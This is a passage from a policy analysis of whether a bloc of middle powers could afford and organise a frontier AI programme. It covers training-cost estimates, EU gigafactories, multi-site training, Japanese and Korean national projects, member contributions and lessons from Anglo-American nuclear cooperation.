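| One leading cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

The first row starts from about $480 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the trend for the largest training runs between 2016 and 2024. It includes electricity and a share of the hardware's price but not salaries. The second row starts from the roughly $3 billion cost of xAI's hardware for the earlier Grok 3 and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year.

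The memo urges caution about these figures, which are probably too low. Its notes report that Anthropic's chief executive expected a single training run to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the memo's figure for that year. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that an AI site of roughly one gigawatt would cost about $30 billion. OpenAI plans 1.2 gigawatts at its site in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* At that price per gigawatt, Abilene alone would cost more than the memo's leading cluster of 2028.

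Leicht's $500 billion estimate is for a much larger project, a four-year programme that starts from nothing and ends with a frontier model in use. The estimate can be reconstructed from its component costs.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | $275–300bn |
| Rented compute until those data centres open | $25bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25bn |
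| Electricity | $3bn |
| Grid improvements and new power stations | $10bn |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |
| Holding political support | $80bn |
| **Sum** | **$486–511bn** |

Blackwell is a recent generation of Nvidia chips, and coding agents are AI programs that write and run software with little supervision. Leicht's figure of 3 million chips assumes that the project needs about as much compute as one large American laboratory has on order. The project would serve fewer customers than the laboratory but might do more research. The price comes to $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the building that houses it and a premium for inexperience and for entering a crowded market. He benchmarks rented compute against the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for xAI's Colossus cluster. His $25 billion would cover twenty months at that rate.

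The staff bill covers about seven founders ($2.5 billion), 150 senior researchers ($10 billion) and a technical staff of 3,000 ($40 billion). Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they lose by leaving American laboratories. The $10 billion for senior researchers is inconsistent with their assumed pay, since 150 people at $5–8 million a year for four years would cost $3–5 billion. The difference is about one per cent of the project's total cost. The $40 billion for technical staff matters more, and it implies average pay of $3.3 million a year per person over the same four years.

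The $80 billion would pay for cheaper electricity for households and industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and money for people whose jobs the project puts at risk. Leicht calls it a package of bribes, though he says some governments are considering such spending anyway. It's the only large item that pooling doesn't make cheaper for each member, because this part of *F* grows as each new member brings its own voters, electricity bills and host regions.

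Leicht calls the total an "informed guess", the chip requirement his "best guess" and the staff figures speculation. He says he is no expert on chips and data centres and that his compute figures might be far off, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. Since chips make up more than half of the total, an error there would change it most. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, the 5 to 6 gigawatts that Leicht has in mind would cost $150–180 billion, and the whole programme $360–390 billion.

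The two estimates differ by more than prices could explain because they count different things. A government that bought the memo's leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would spend about $40 billion, a seventh of Leicht's estimate for chips. The rest of his chips would run experiments, most of which never become a product. They would also refine models after the main training run, power the project's own coding agents and train successive generations. According to the memo's notes, its figures aren't annual budgets, and a leading laboratory may undertake several such projects a year. The memo's claim that training costs "remain within the reach" of a coordinated group is therefore reasonable for a single run, but a group that could afford one run could still fall behind the following year.

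### What the programme would cost its members

Leicht thinks the most likely founding members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Their combined GDP is roughly $25 trillion, so spending $125 billion a year for four years would take about 0.5 per cent of it. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, combined GDP would be about $35 trillion and the share would fall below 0.4 per cent. Germany acting alone would have to spend 2.5 per cent of its GDP, which is about $5 trillion, every year.

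Rich countries can raise half a per cent of GDP. Leicht compares the total with Germany's special debt packages and with what governments spent to shield their economies from Covid and the energy crisis. He expects governments to pay most of it, because private investors in these countries couldn't fund a project of this size. In return, the governments would own the laboratory, as European states owned Airbus in its early years, and could later sell shares.

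Unlike an ordinary debt package, this one would spend more than half of its money on chips and data centres, and most of the chip money would go to an American supplier outside the bloc. The four-year total also covers only the work up to the first frontier model, while the frontier keeps moving. Leicht expects governments would have to keep subsidising the laboratory until it won enough customers. He doubts any cabinet will approve such a plan for a technology that ministers still regard as speculative.

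### What Europe has and what it has ordered

Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. According to the memo, which uses Epoch AI data, the United States had 1,079,000 in October 2025, China had 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 had only 79,000 between them. The memo puts the American share of the world's total at about three quarters, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5. Grimm's *Building liberal compute* has nearly the same split, with 74 per cent for the United States, 14 for China and 6 for Europe.

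These shares are less certain than they look, because the country figures cover less than a tenth of the world's AI chips. The three counts add up to about 1.4 million, while Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The shares are right only if the remaining chips are distributed in much the same way.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that European developers are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

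The EU's main answer is to build very large data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 it invited consortia of companies, investors and public bodies to bid for up to seven of them. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. The headline budget is €30 billion (about $34 billion, according to DW, 2026), of which €20 billion would be private money.

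Very little of the public money is certain yet. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (2026) reports that in the first phase the EU would give up to €100 million to each of the four smaller projects and up to €200 million to each of the three larger ones. This €1 billion total is the only firm EU commitment, and member states are expected to match it. A second phase could add €4 billion, but Open Future notes that further EU funding depends on the next long-term EU budget. The first phase also buys far fewer than 600,000 chips. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reports that each site must at first install at least 25,000, as many as Europe's most powerful public AI centre has now. Seven sites at that minimum would have 175,000.

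The timetable is slow by the field's standards. The memo expected five gigafactories by 2027, but under the tender, contracts are due in 2027 and sites have up to 18 months after signature to start operating, so some might not open until 2029. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking through which the EU and its partner states run their supercomputers, has since extended the deadline, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists dates in December 2026 and February 2027.

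The gigafactories also aren't a frontier programme. The consortia will own and operate them, and EuroHPC JU and the participating states will buy computing time, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Start-ups, universities and ministries will want some of that time. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) points out that the chips will still come from American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Agence Europe reports that countries outside the EU that share its values may take part, but all the hardware must be in an EU country, which would limit the appeal to a member such as Canada that wants to host some of it.

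The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge is much smaller and closer to what Abecassis and colleagues have in mind. Launched in February 2026, it is a competition to train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. On 19 June, a week after the United States suspended access to Fable 5, the Commission named the winner as EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EUROPA will build a model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

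The Commission says the model should perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities", but the computing capacity on offer makes that unlikely. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner receives up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. Even if EuroHPC owned all of the roughly 123,000 H100-equivalents operating in Europe at the start of 2026, that share would be about 3,000. Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 300,000 by Epoch AI's count in late 2025. A large number of parameters would not make up the difference, because a model's ability also depends on how much computation is used to train it. EUROPA could still produce a good multilingual model for public offices, and it will train people to build one.

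### How several sites can train one model

Seven separate data centres are less useful than one of the same total size unless they can train the same model together, which until recently they couldn't. In the usual training method, each group of chips processes a different batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. All the groups then exchange these changes before any of them continues. The exchange is quick inside one building, but between countries it can take longer than the computation.

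In 2023 Google researchers published a method called DiLoCo that makes the exchange much rarer. It works as follows:

1. Each site starts with a full copy of the model and its own portion of the training data.
2. The site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, *H*.
3. It subtracts its new parameters, *θₘ*, from the parameters it started with, *θ*. The difference is the net change from all those steps.
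4. A coordinator averages the differences from all *M* sites, Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*), and uses the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site replaces its own copy with the updated model and begins again.

The sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, so traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Epoch AI reports that the method's inventors could set *H* as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also round the numbers before sending them. For a 400-billion-parameter model, one full set of changes is 1.6 terabytes at ordinary precision, which takes about two minutes to send over a 100-gigabit link. Rounding to four bits per number cuts that to 16 seconds. A 16-second pause every hundred steps is tolerable, and newer versions of the method avoid most of it by sending one part of the model at a time while training continues.

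Splitting training across sites lowers the model's quality, although researchers disagree about how much. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. At that rate, a bloc with eight sites would get the results that about two thirds of its chips could produce at a single site. Google's newer *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary training at the sizes it tested.

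With the newer version, sites also no longer have to wait for all the others. The coordinator updates the model once a minimum number of sites has reported, and a site that has failed picks up the current model when it returns. Google's team simulated 2.4 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. The chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time as a single cluster and 80 per cent of the time when divided into eight independent groups. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips, so the result for millions depends on the simulation.

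A bloc could therefore continue a training run if one member withdrew its site. But each site holds a full copy of the model, so the departing member would keep one, and a spy would need to break into only the least secure site.

A leading company has already trained a large model across more than one site, but independent groups that pool computers over the internet are far behind. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes one developer working across many sites from many contributors working together, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as its example of the first. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest completed runs by independent groups had used about a thousandth of the compute behind models like Grok 4. The largest model from those runs had 40 billion parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter run was under way. Such runs were growing by about 20 times a year, but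 Epoch AI doubted that they would reach the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small firms can't gather enough chips.

A bloc's hardware would resemble OpenAI's, with a few large data centres and dedicated cables, but its ownership would resemble that of the internet groups. Public attempts at this combination have been modest. Ciccone (2025) presented a plan to train a 14-billion-parameter model across at least three European institutions. EuroHPC JU granted computing time from November 2025 for a test with 32 billion parameters (*Joint Proof of Concept*). Either project would give engineers useful practice, but both are tiny compared with a frontier model.

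### Pooling sites does not add chips

*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, concludes that these methods would ease two of the three obstacles it examines in Europe. The first is electricity. Utilities commit power more readily to several medium sites than to one very large site, and sites in different countries can wait in separate grid-connection queues at the same time. Data centres that can slow down when the grid is strained also free capacity for other users.

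The second obstacle is politics. Splitting the project across several sites would help, because more governments could host part of it and countries outside the EU could join more easily. This may be worth more to a bloc than the electricity advantage, since an argument over which country gets a single giant data centre could easily delay the project by a year.

The third obstacle is the supply of chips, which distributed training does not increase. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, writing for RAND, put Europe's operating stock at 123,000 H100-equivalents, against about 1.4 million in the United States. Counting all confirmed and likely plans, they expect Europe to reach about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe would go from roughly an eleventh of the American total to at most a sixth, but the absolute gap would grow more than tenfold. These figures probably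 overstate Europe's relative position, because they include European projects that are likely but not confirmed and give only a minimum for the United States. *Compute Forecast*, a separate and more pessimistic projection, gives Europe only 3 to 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of the decade, against about 70 per cent for the United States.

Whether pooled resources could build a frontier model depends on which cost estimate one believes. At the tender's average budget, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would cost about $5.7 billion. The memo projected that cost for the leading cluster of 2026, but the gigafactory would open at least two years later. All seven gigafactories together would cost $34 billion, well above the $20.6 billion the memo projected for the leading cluster of 2028. By the memo's measure, distributed training could let the seven second-rank clusters work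 as one first-rank cluster. This would require funding for the second phase, American permission to buy the chips, and an agreement to give the project nearly all the computing time that other users expect to buy.

The seven sites would have only a fifth of the chips Leicht thinks the project needs. Even all of Europe's planned compute would not be enough. A Blackwell chip does the work of at least two H100s, so his 3 million chips are equivalent to more than 6 million H100s, nearly twice what RAND expects the whole continent to have in 2030. Canada, Japan and other members would add some capacity, but a bloc that accepted his estimate would still have to order most of the chips. Abecassis and colleagues also call for much more investment to keep up as the frontier advances, but they are more hopeful than Leicht because they expect the bloc to use its chips better.

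### The hope for a cheaper method

There is some evidence that a group of middle powers could build a competitive model without matching the leading developers' spending. Abecassis and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to Mistral, which came close to the best models while spending less. They also argue that larger training runs may stop bringing much improvement, and that further progress in reasoning may need new algorithms, which a bloc could specialise in finding. In their memo, they propose many small exploratory projects and a few large ones that train the biggest models, with particular attention to making systems trustworthy.

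Leicht considers most of this wishful. The famous figure of a few million dollars for a Chinese model, even if correct, covers only the final training run, not the experiments that made it possible. He mentions two laboratories looking for alternatives to today's approach: Ami, founded by Yann LeCun, and LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the memo's writers. He thinks their hopes are "not entirely misplaced" but calls them long shots. If a better approach exists, he expects a developer with more chips and researchers to find it first.

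Making the current method more efficient is different from finding a new one. If a bloc learned to train the same model with half the compute, American laboratories could adopt the technique and use their existing chips to train a model that would previously have needed twice as many. The bloc would get a given level of ability for less money, which is valuable for a hospital or a tax office, but it would be no closer to the frontier. DeepSeek and Mistral fit this pattern, since both developed good, cheap models without taking the lead.

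A different method could change the ranking, but only if it met three demanding conditions. It would have to work on the tasks that matter most. It would have to gain little from extra compute, because otherwise the developers with the most chips would soon get better results from it. And the bloc would have to keep it secret long enough to benefit. Secrecy would be hard to maintain under Leicht's plan, which relies on researchers from American laboratories bringing their employers' methods with them, because researchers could take the bloc's methods to those laboratories just as easily. If each condition independently had a one-in-three chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance of all three holding would be 1 in 27.

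The research can be worth funding even though it is unlikely to succeed. Ten billion dollars for such projects would be two per cent of Leicht's total, and he accepts them as part of a broad portfolio. The memo also proposes that the bloc train very large models. The danger is that governments choose the research because it is cheap and then count it as their frontier programme. Leicht accuses EU institutions of already doing this by announcing high ambitions and then funding basic research that will produce results too late.

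## Which members' capabilities fit together?

Meta has plenty of chips and data but has struggled to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think this is partly because it has too few leading researchers. A bloc could be just as unbalanced if it admitted several states with cheap electricity but none with people who can train a model.

Two states' assets are complementary if they are worth more together than apart, and duplicate if they do the same job. Singh and Sengupta build complementarity into their model of sovereignty. A country's control over its own AI models depends partly on what it spends on them directly and partly on the term

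θ*DC*,

where *D* is its capacity in data, *C* is its capacity in compute (both between 0 and 1), and θ is the strength of the link between them. Because this term is a product, a country with plenty of one and little of the other gains almost nothing from it.

Singh and Sengupta apply the model to single countries, but it extends easily to two that pool their spending. Spending has diminishing returns in the model, so the partners' shortfalls from 1 multiply. Suppose a country scores 0.8 on compute and 0.2 on data, so that the product, *DC*, is 0.16. If it joins a country with the opposite scores, the shortfall on each is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so both scores rise to 0.84 and the product to 0.71. If it joins a country with the same scores, compute rises to 0.96 but data only to 0.36, and the product is 0.35.

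Members can usefully duplicate some capabilities. Two data centres with 25,000 chips each can give one project 50,000, and members can pool money in the same way. But a second general-purpose model, trained from scratch on much the same text, adds little unless the first becomes unavailable.

### What each candidate could bring

Countries can combine their assets in two ways. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends "balanced interdependence", in which each country makes a different part of a shared product. One example is the supply chain for photonic chips, which move data with light. France's Soitec makes the base material, and Sweden's Sivers Semiconductors makes lasers. *Capability club*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), suggests sharing similar assets. The EU would let other members use its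 gigafactories if they paid a reasonable contribution and opened their own computing centres in return.

| Candidate | Main strengths | Named asset or figure, 2025–2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU as a whole | Money, large market, public purchasing | Up to €10bn of public money for gigafactories | Brookings |
| Germany | Industry, power in former industrial zones | Jupiter supercomputer, 24,000 GPUs | Abecassis and colleagues; Leicht |
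| France | Nuclear power, a model developer | Mistral; Alice Recoque supercomputer, planned for 2026 | Abecassis and colleagues; Leicht |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking machines | ASML | Liu |
| United Kingdom | Researchers, capable government | AI Research Resource; a state fund that has invested in Isomorphic Labs | ECFR; Liu |
| Canada | Researchers, data-centre sites | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy; Cohere, a model developer | ECFR; Leicht |
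| Japan | Robotics, industrial data, chip materials | Noetra, about 27,500 planned Nvidia GPUs | Brookings |
| South Korea | Memory chips, electronics, models | Eight notable AI models in 2025 (US 59, China 35) | Brookings |
| Australia | Data-centre sites | Renewable power mix | Leicht |
| Nordic countries | Renewable power, Finnish nuclear power | Sivers Semiconductors | Leicht; Liu |
| India | Data in many languages, public digital systems | IndiaAI Mission, about $1.14bn; Sarvam, a model developer | Singh and Sengupta |

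Electricity and building sites are the easiest inputs to replace. Leicht names Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal for renewable power, France and Finland for nuclear power, and parts of Germany where heavy industry has left spare grid capacity. He doesn't say how much of his project's 5 to 6 gigawatts each place could supply, but none of them looks essential.

Chip inputs are much harder to replace. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply American industry with lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers, materials and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that feeds an AI processor), according to Brookings. South Korea has two of the world's three biggest memory makers, Samsung and SK hynix (The Straits Times, *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*). These inputs are valuable to the bloc mainly because outsiders need them.

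Manufacturers' industrial data is valuable because few others have it. Brookings cites the data that Japanese manufacturers collect from their factory floors and machines. Competitors are reluctant to share this data, so Brookings recommends federated training, in which each company trains the shared model on its own premises and keeps its raw data there.

Europe could supply the most money, but its institutions would be slow to release it. Brookings estimates that a middle-power effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding instruments could provide only tens of billions. The EU could borrow more, but its member states must agree unanimously on its long-term budget, and repayment of its pandemic borrowing technically begins in 2028.

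Public purchasing would be an easier place to start. If Japanese hospitals and German railways promised in advance to buy from one another's suppliers, a developer could borrow against the orders and learn from the systems in use. Brookings recommends making such promises binding and reciprocal. A large state with no scarce technology could still be a useful member because it would bring customers.

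### Noetra: 44 investors and one supplier of chips

Japan has pooled complementary assets within a single country. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda founded Noetra, the robotics venture that Brookings's plan starts with. According to Noetra's launch announcement, its 44 investors include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron, Nippon Steel, the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, and several banks and insurers. The founders are lending engineers, as are the national research institute AIST and the AI company Preferred Networks.

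The government also contributes money through a project called FRONTia. Tom's Hardware reports that Noetra and AIST won a public tender on 30 June 2026 to run it. IDC (2026), a market research company, puts the project's total funding at one trillion yen, including 387.3 billion in the first year.

Noetra will start on rented Japanese computing infrastructure. It plans to begin building its own data centre in April 2027 and to open it in June 2028, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The processors alone would cost about $1.5 billion if Nvidia charges $55,000 per chip, as Morgan Stanley expects, according to Tom's Hardware. Noetra aims to develop a model for language and reasoning first, in stages from the year ending March 2027. It wants to have a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that understands the physical world well enough to work in it around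 fiscal 2030.

The project therefore combines money, engineers, customers and expertise that no single Japanese company has. Its investors have been clearer about supplying people than data. The launch announcement lists no data set that any of them will contribute, and SoftBank's chief executive spoke of using industrial data securely "within Japan". Foreign access to the models is also unsettled. IT-Online's *Japan, Nvidia launch world's first national AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Noetra will make its pretrained weights broadly available to domestic developers and companies, but Noetra says only that it will release models externally in stages.

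A German hospital can't yet count on access to the data or the weights, and Japan joining a bloc wouldn't automatically provide it. The Japanese government could promise access to whatever its funding contract covers. The bloc would probably have to negotiate for factory data with the companies that own it.

### South Korea: from rival teams to one project

South Korea's science ministry started with a contest, launched in June 2025, to build a Korean model at least 95 per cent as good as the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) recounts in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry chose five teams, gave them public support and planned to eliminate all but two.

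In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, from Korea's sovereign AI contest because it had adapted existing foreign models instead of training from scratch as the rules required, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. A start-up called Motif Technologies joined later, and the ministry eliminated it in August, although its model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Motif's model scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's, as Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

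Motif lost because experts and users controlled 60 of the 100 points. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that the ministry praised LG for reliability, SK Telecom for mathematics and large commercial deployments, and Upstage for its work with the web portal Daum and the Korean chip company FuriosaAI. These strengths complement each other. A joint team might have combined Motif's model with SK Telecom's customers, but the companies had little reason to form one in an elimination contest.

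In August the vice minister responsible, Ryu Je-myung, said the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. That autumn he said it had widened since Mythos appeared in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. By then the ministry had consulted about ten industry experts, who reportedly agreed that South Korea needed to invest on an entirely different scale.

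The South Korean government is responding with a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won is for training data, according to Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Participating companies must match the public investment. The science ministry will choose one lead developer, which may be a consortium, and concentrate chips, data and talent on its project from March 2027, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports that it gives the ministry 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent.

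The chip budget allows about $290,000 per GPU, more than five times Morgan Stanley's estimate for a Rubin chip, so it presumably also pays for servers, buildings and running costs. Korea JoongAng Daily wrote in the autumn that the government had no specific plan for this money.

The old contest continues, with more emphasis on industrial uses. An industry official told Nam that it had enlarged the pool of trained people, and several Korean teams can now build a large model. But it spread scarce chips across teams doing similar work. A bloc could repeat this on a larger scale if every member kept its own national AI champion. Mistral, Cohere, Sarvam, Noetra and the Korean finalists would all be training language models and mostly buying chips from the same American company.

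### Would the researchers come home?

Abecassis and colleagues base their hopes for talent on the 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers who have ties outside the United States and China. According to their notes, they took the list from researchers tagged "machine learning" on Google Scholar on 25 October 2025 and counted anyone who originally came from a country other than those two or currently worked in one.

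The figure therefore combines people a bloc would have to recruit from California with people who already work in Paris or Toronto. The memo doesn't give the size of each group. The figure also covers the entire rest of the world, which is much larger than any likely bloc.

Even a better count would not show who is willing to move, because it leaves out a researcher's salary, unvested shares, family and opinion of the new employer. Citations also build up over a career, so the list favours people with famous older papers. Leading laboratories keep their most important methods secret, as the memo notes, so an engineer who has just trained a frontier model may have published little about it.

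Leicht's plan is more realistic about what it would take to move people. He assumes that patriotism alone won't be enough, and budgets $65 billion for about 3,000 technical staff, most of them from frontier laboratories. The 87 famous names are few by comparison, but they could still matter a great deal as founders, because he expects researchers to follow leaders whose judgment they respect.

The Frontier AI Initiative that France and Germany announced in November 2025 aims to attract 30 top researchers, according to ECFR. Backing from these researchers would be better evidence than citations that a bloc could recruit them, though supporting a project is easier than moving for it. A bloc could learn more by making conditional offers to a few dozen senior people, with a stated salary, location and amount of compute, and counting how many accept.

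### The inputs that no member supplies

None of the candidates supplies the leading AI processors, which American companies design. Brookings suggests supporting Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and developing chips that run industrial models efficiently. It accepts that these measures wouldn't close the gap in frontier compute.

The candidates also lack a frontier laboratory and therefore frontier coding agents, which Leicht's project would at first have to rent. Enlarging the bloc wouldn't supply a leading processor or a frontier laboratory, because none of the candidates has either. New members can only help pay for a substitute or give the American supplier another reason to keep selling.

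### What is a replaceable member worth?

Members will disagree about what each contribution deserves. One way to calculate each member's share is the Shapley value. This is the average value a member adds when it joins the group, taken across every order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose a project is worth 12 and needs three members: A supplies money, B supplies researchers and C hosts the data centres. Any two of them alone produce nothing, so whoever arrives last adds the full 12. There are six possible orders, and each member is last in two of them. Each is therefore due

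12 × 2/6 = 4.

Now add D, which can host the data centres in place of C. The project still needs A, B and at least one host. Four members can arrive in 24 orders. C completes the project only if A and B have both arrived and D has not, which happens in two orders, ABCD and BACD. The same is true of D. A and B complete it in ten orders each. The shares become:

| Member | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
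| A | 12 × 2/6 = 4 | 12 × 10/24 = 5 |
| B | 12 × 2/6 = 4 | 12 × 10/24 = 5 |
| C | 12 × 2/6 = 4 | 12 × 2/24 = 1 |
| D | – | 12 × 2/24 = 1 |

The project can now survive if C leaves. C's data centres are as good as before, but its claim has fallen from 4 to 1, so C has a strong reason to keep D out. If the others promised C its original 4 and gave D 1, A and B would have 7 left between them, one less than they started with. They would then have no reason to admit D either, unless they thought C might leave.

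Suppose, for illustration, that C has a one-in-four chance of dropping out. Without D, the project is worth 9 on average and each member is due 3. If D joins and is equally likely to drop out, independently of C, the chance of losing both hosts is one in 16, and the project's average value rises to 11.25. The bloc could give C its original 3 and D 1, leaving 7.25 for A and B, compared with 6 before. A, B and D would gain and C would lose nothing, but only because the agreement protects C from the full effect of having a rival.

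Liu describes, for example, how Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Liu treats the episode as damage to a regional supply chain, but building up domestic producers was also a sensible precaution for South Korea, and it reduced Japan's power to do the same thing again. Liu's balanced interdependence, with a different specialist at each step, spreads power more evenly, but it also lets any one specialist stop production if no one else can do its job.

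### Choosing members

A bloc should judge a candidate by what it adds to the existing members. For a group of the EU and Canada, another good data centre site, even a cheaper one, is worth less than South Korea's memory industry. India would add languages and a large public sector that uses AI, but Singh and Sengupta find that it has weak control over models, limited research investment and a shortage of advanced skills. India would therefore fit better with members that have compute and model developers than with members that mainly need them.

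The bloc would still want some duplicate capabilities. It could have several data-centre hosts and more than one team able to maintain its models, because substitutes are available for both and losing the only host or team could stop the project. The substitutes should face different risks, since a second host gives little protection if the same American tariff threat would drive out both. To persuade replaceable members to accept rivals, the bloc could sign long contracts with them before the rivals join, paying them for the capacity they provide.

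The bloc can't duplicate every capability. No other candidate has an equivalent of ASML, and replacing South Korea's memory makers would take years. Members this hard to replace can claim a large share under the Shapley calculation, and they may want even more if they have good offers elsewhere. A member due 4 inside the bloc has little reason to stay if Washington offers it 5 in a separate deal that would weaken the others.

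The countries with scarce assets are also among the least likely to join. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably commit, because all three depend on American security guarantees or hope for favourable treatment from Washington. He thinks the likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, which have plenty of money and sites, some model developers and ASML, but no large memory-chip industry and much less robotics than a group with Japan. He would leave places open for the other three. The founders would have to design a project that works without Asian memory chips and robotics, and decide how much of their own share to give up if any of the other three later ask to join.

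## What does nuclear cooperation show about promises of access?

A country that gives up its own model developer to join a bloc has to trust the other members to keep sharing for years. Governments have made similar promises about nuclear technology since 1943. As with AI, a few suppliers controlled the hardest steps, the same equipment had civil and military uses, and governments could ban exports at short notice. Enough time has passed to see which promises were kept and what countries did when they were not.

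### Britain's wartime promises

Britain already had an atomic bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, when Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to merge it with the American one. Building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would have wasted wartime resources, so the United States took on most of the construction. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, scientists working on the same problems would share everything, but information about designing, building and running large plants would pass only under ad hoc arrangements, where these helped to finish the bomb sooner. The US president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any commercial benefits after the war. Britain therefore relied on the United States to build the plants without having a firm right to learn how to build them itself.

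In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill made a broader promise at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They initialled a note saying that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". When Roosevelt died seven months later, American officials had no authenticated copy, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. The reply, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, explains that a trusted officer had flown out a photograph of the note.

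In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a third text, which called for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it meant. Arneson, a State Department adviser, summarised the argument in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, held that Britain was entitled to help with its reactors because it had given up its own work during the war. Truman answered that the words covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. His negotiators also feared that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, and they disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

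Congress then made the argument irrelevant by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. It banned sharing secret nuclear data with any foreign country and allowed the death penalty for the worst offences. The law broke the promise in the Quebec Agreement, but Congress had never accepted that promise. Most members didn't know about the agreement because both governments had kept it secret.

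Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain, which had no large reactors yet, accumulated far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they made a new agreement, the *Modus Vivendi*. By Arneson's account, the United States then received most of the available ore and Britain ran its stocks down to what it currently needed. In return Britain got exchanges in nine areas of research, but only as far as national laws allowed, including the law it was trying to get round. The Americans interpreted even these exchanges more narrowly than the British wanted. Britain had also given up its wartime right to consent before the United States used the bomb.

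The British government decided to build its own bomb partly because it feared the Soviet Union, but according to the historian Andrew Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, it also distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power. In 1949 the United States offered to set aside American bombs for British use if Britain scaled back its programme. Britain refused to depend on anyone else for such a weapon and made a counter-offer, but American opposition and the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs in early 1950 ended the talks.

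### What restored British access?

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a thermonuclear one in November 1957, then signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States in July 1958. This history only partly supports the idea that a dependent country should build the technology itself because the supplier will then resume cooperation.

Britain's 1952 test did not restore its access. A month later the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device, and Britain was years behind again. Sir Leonard Owen, a British nuclear engineer quoted by the UK Defence Journal, called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened", because it made Britain think for itself. That may be true of British engineering, but it took nearly six more years to persuade the United States to restore access.

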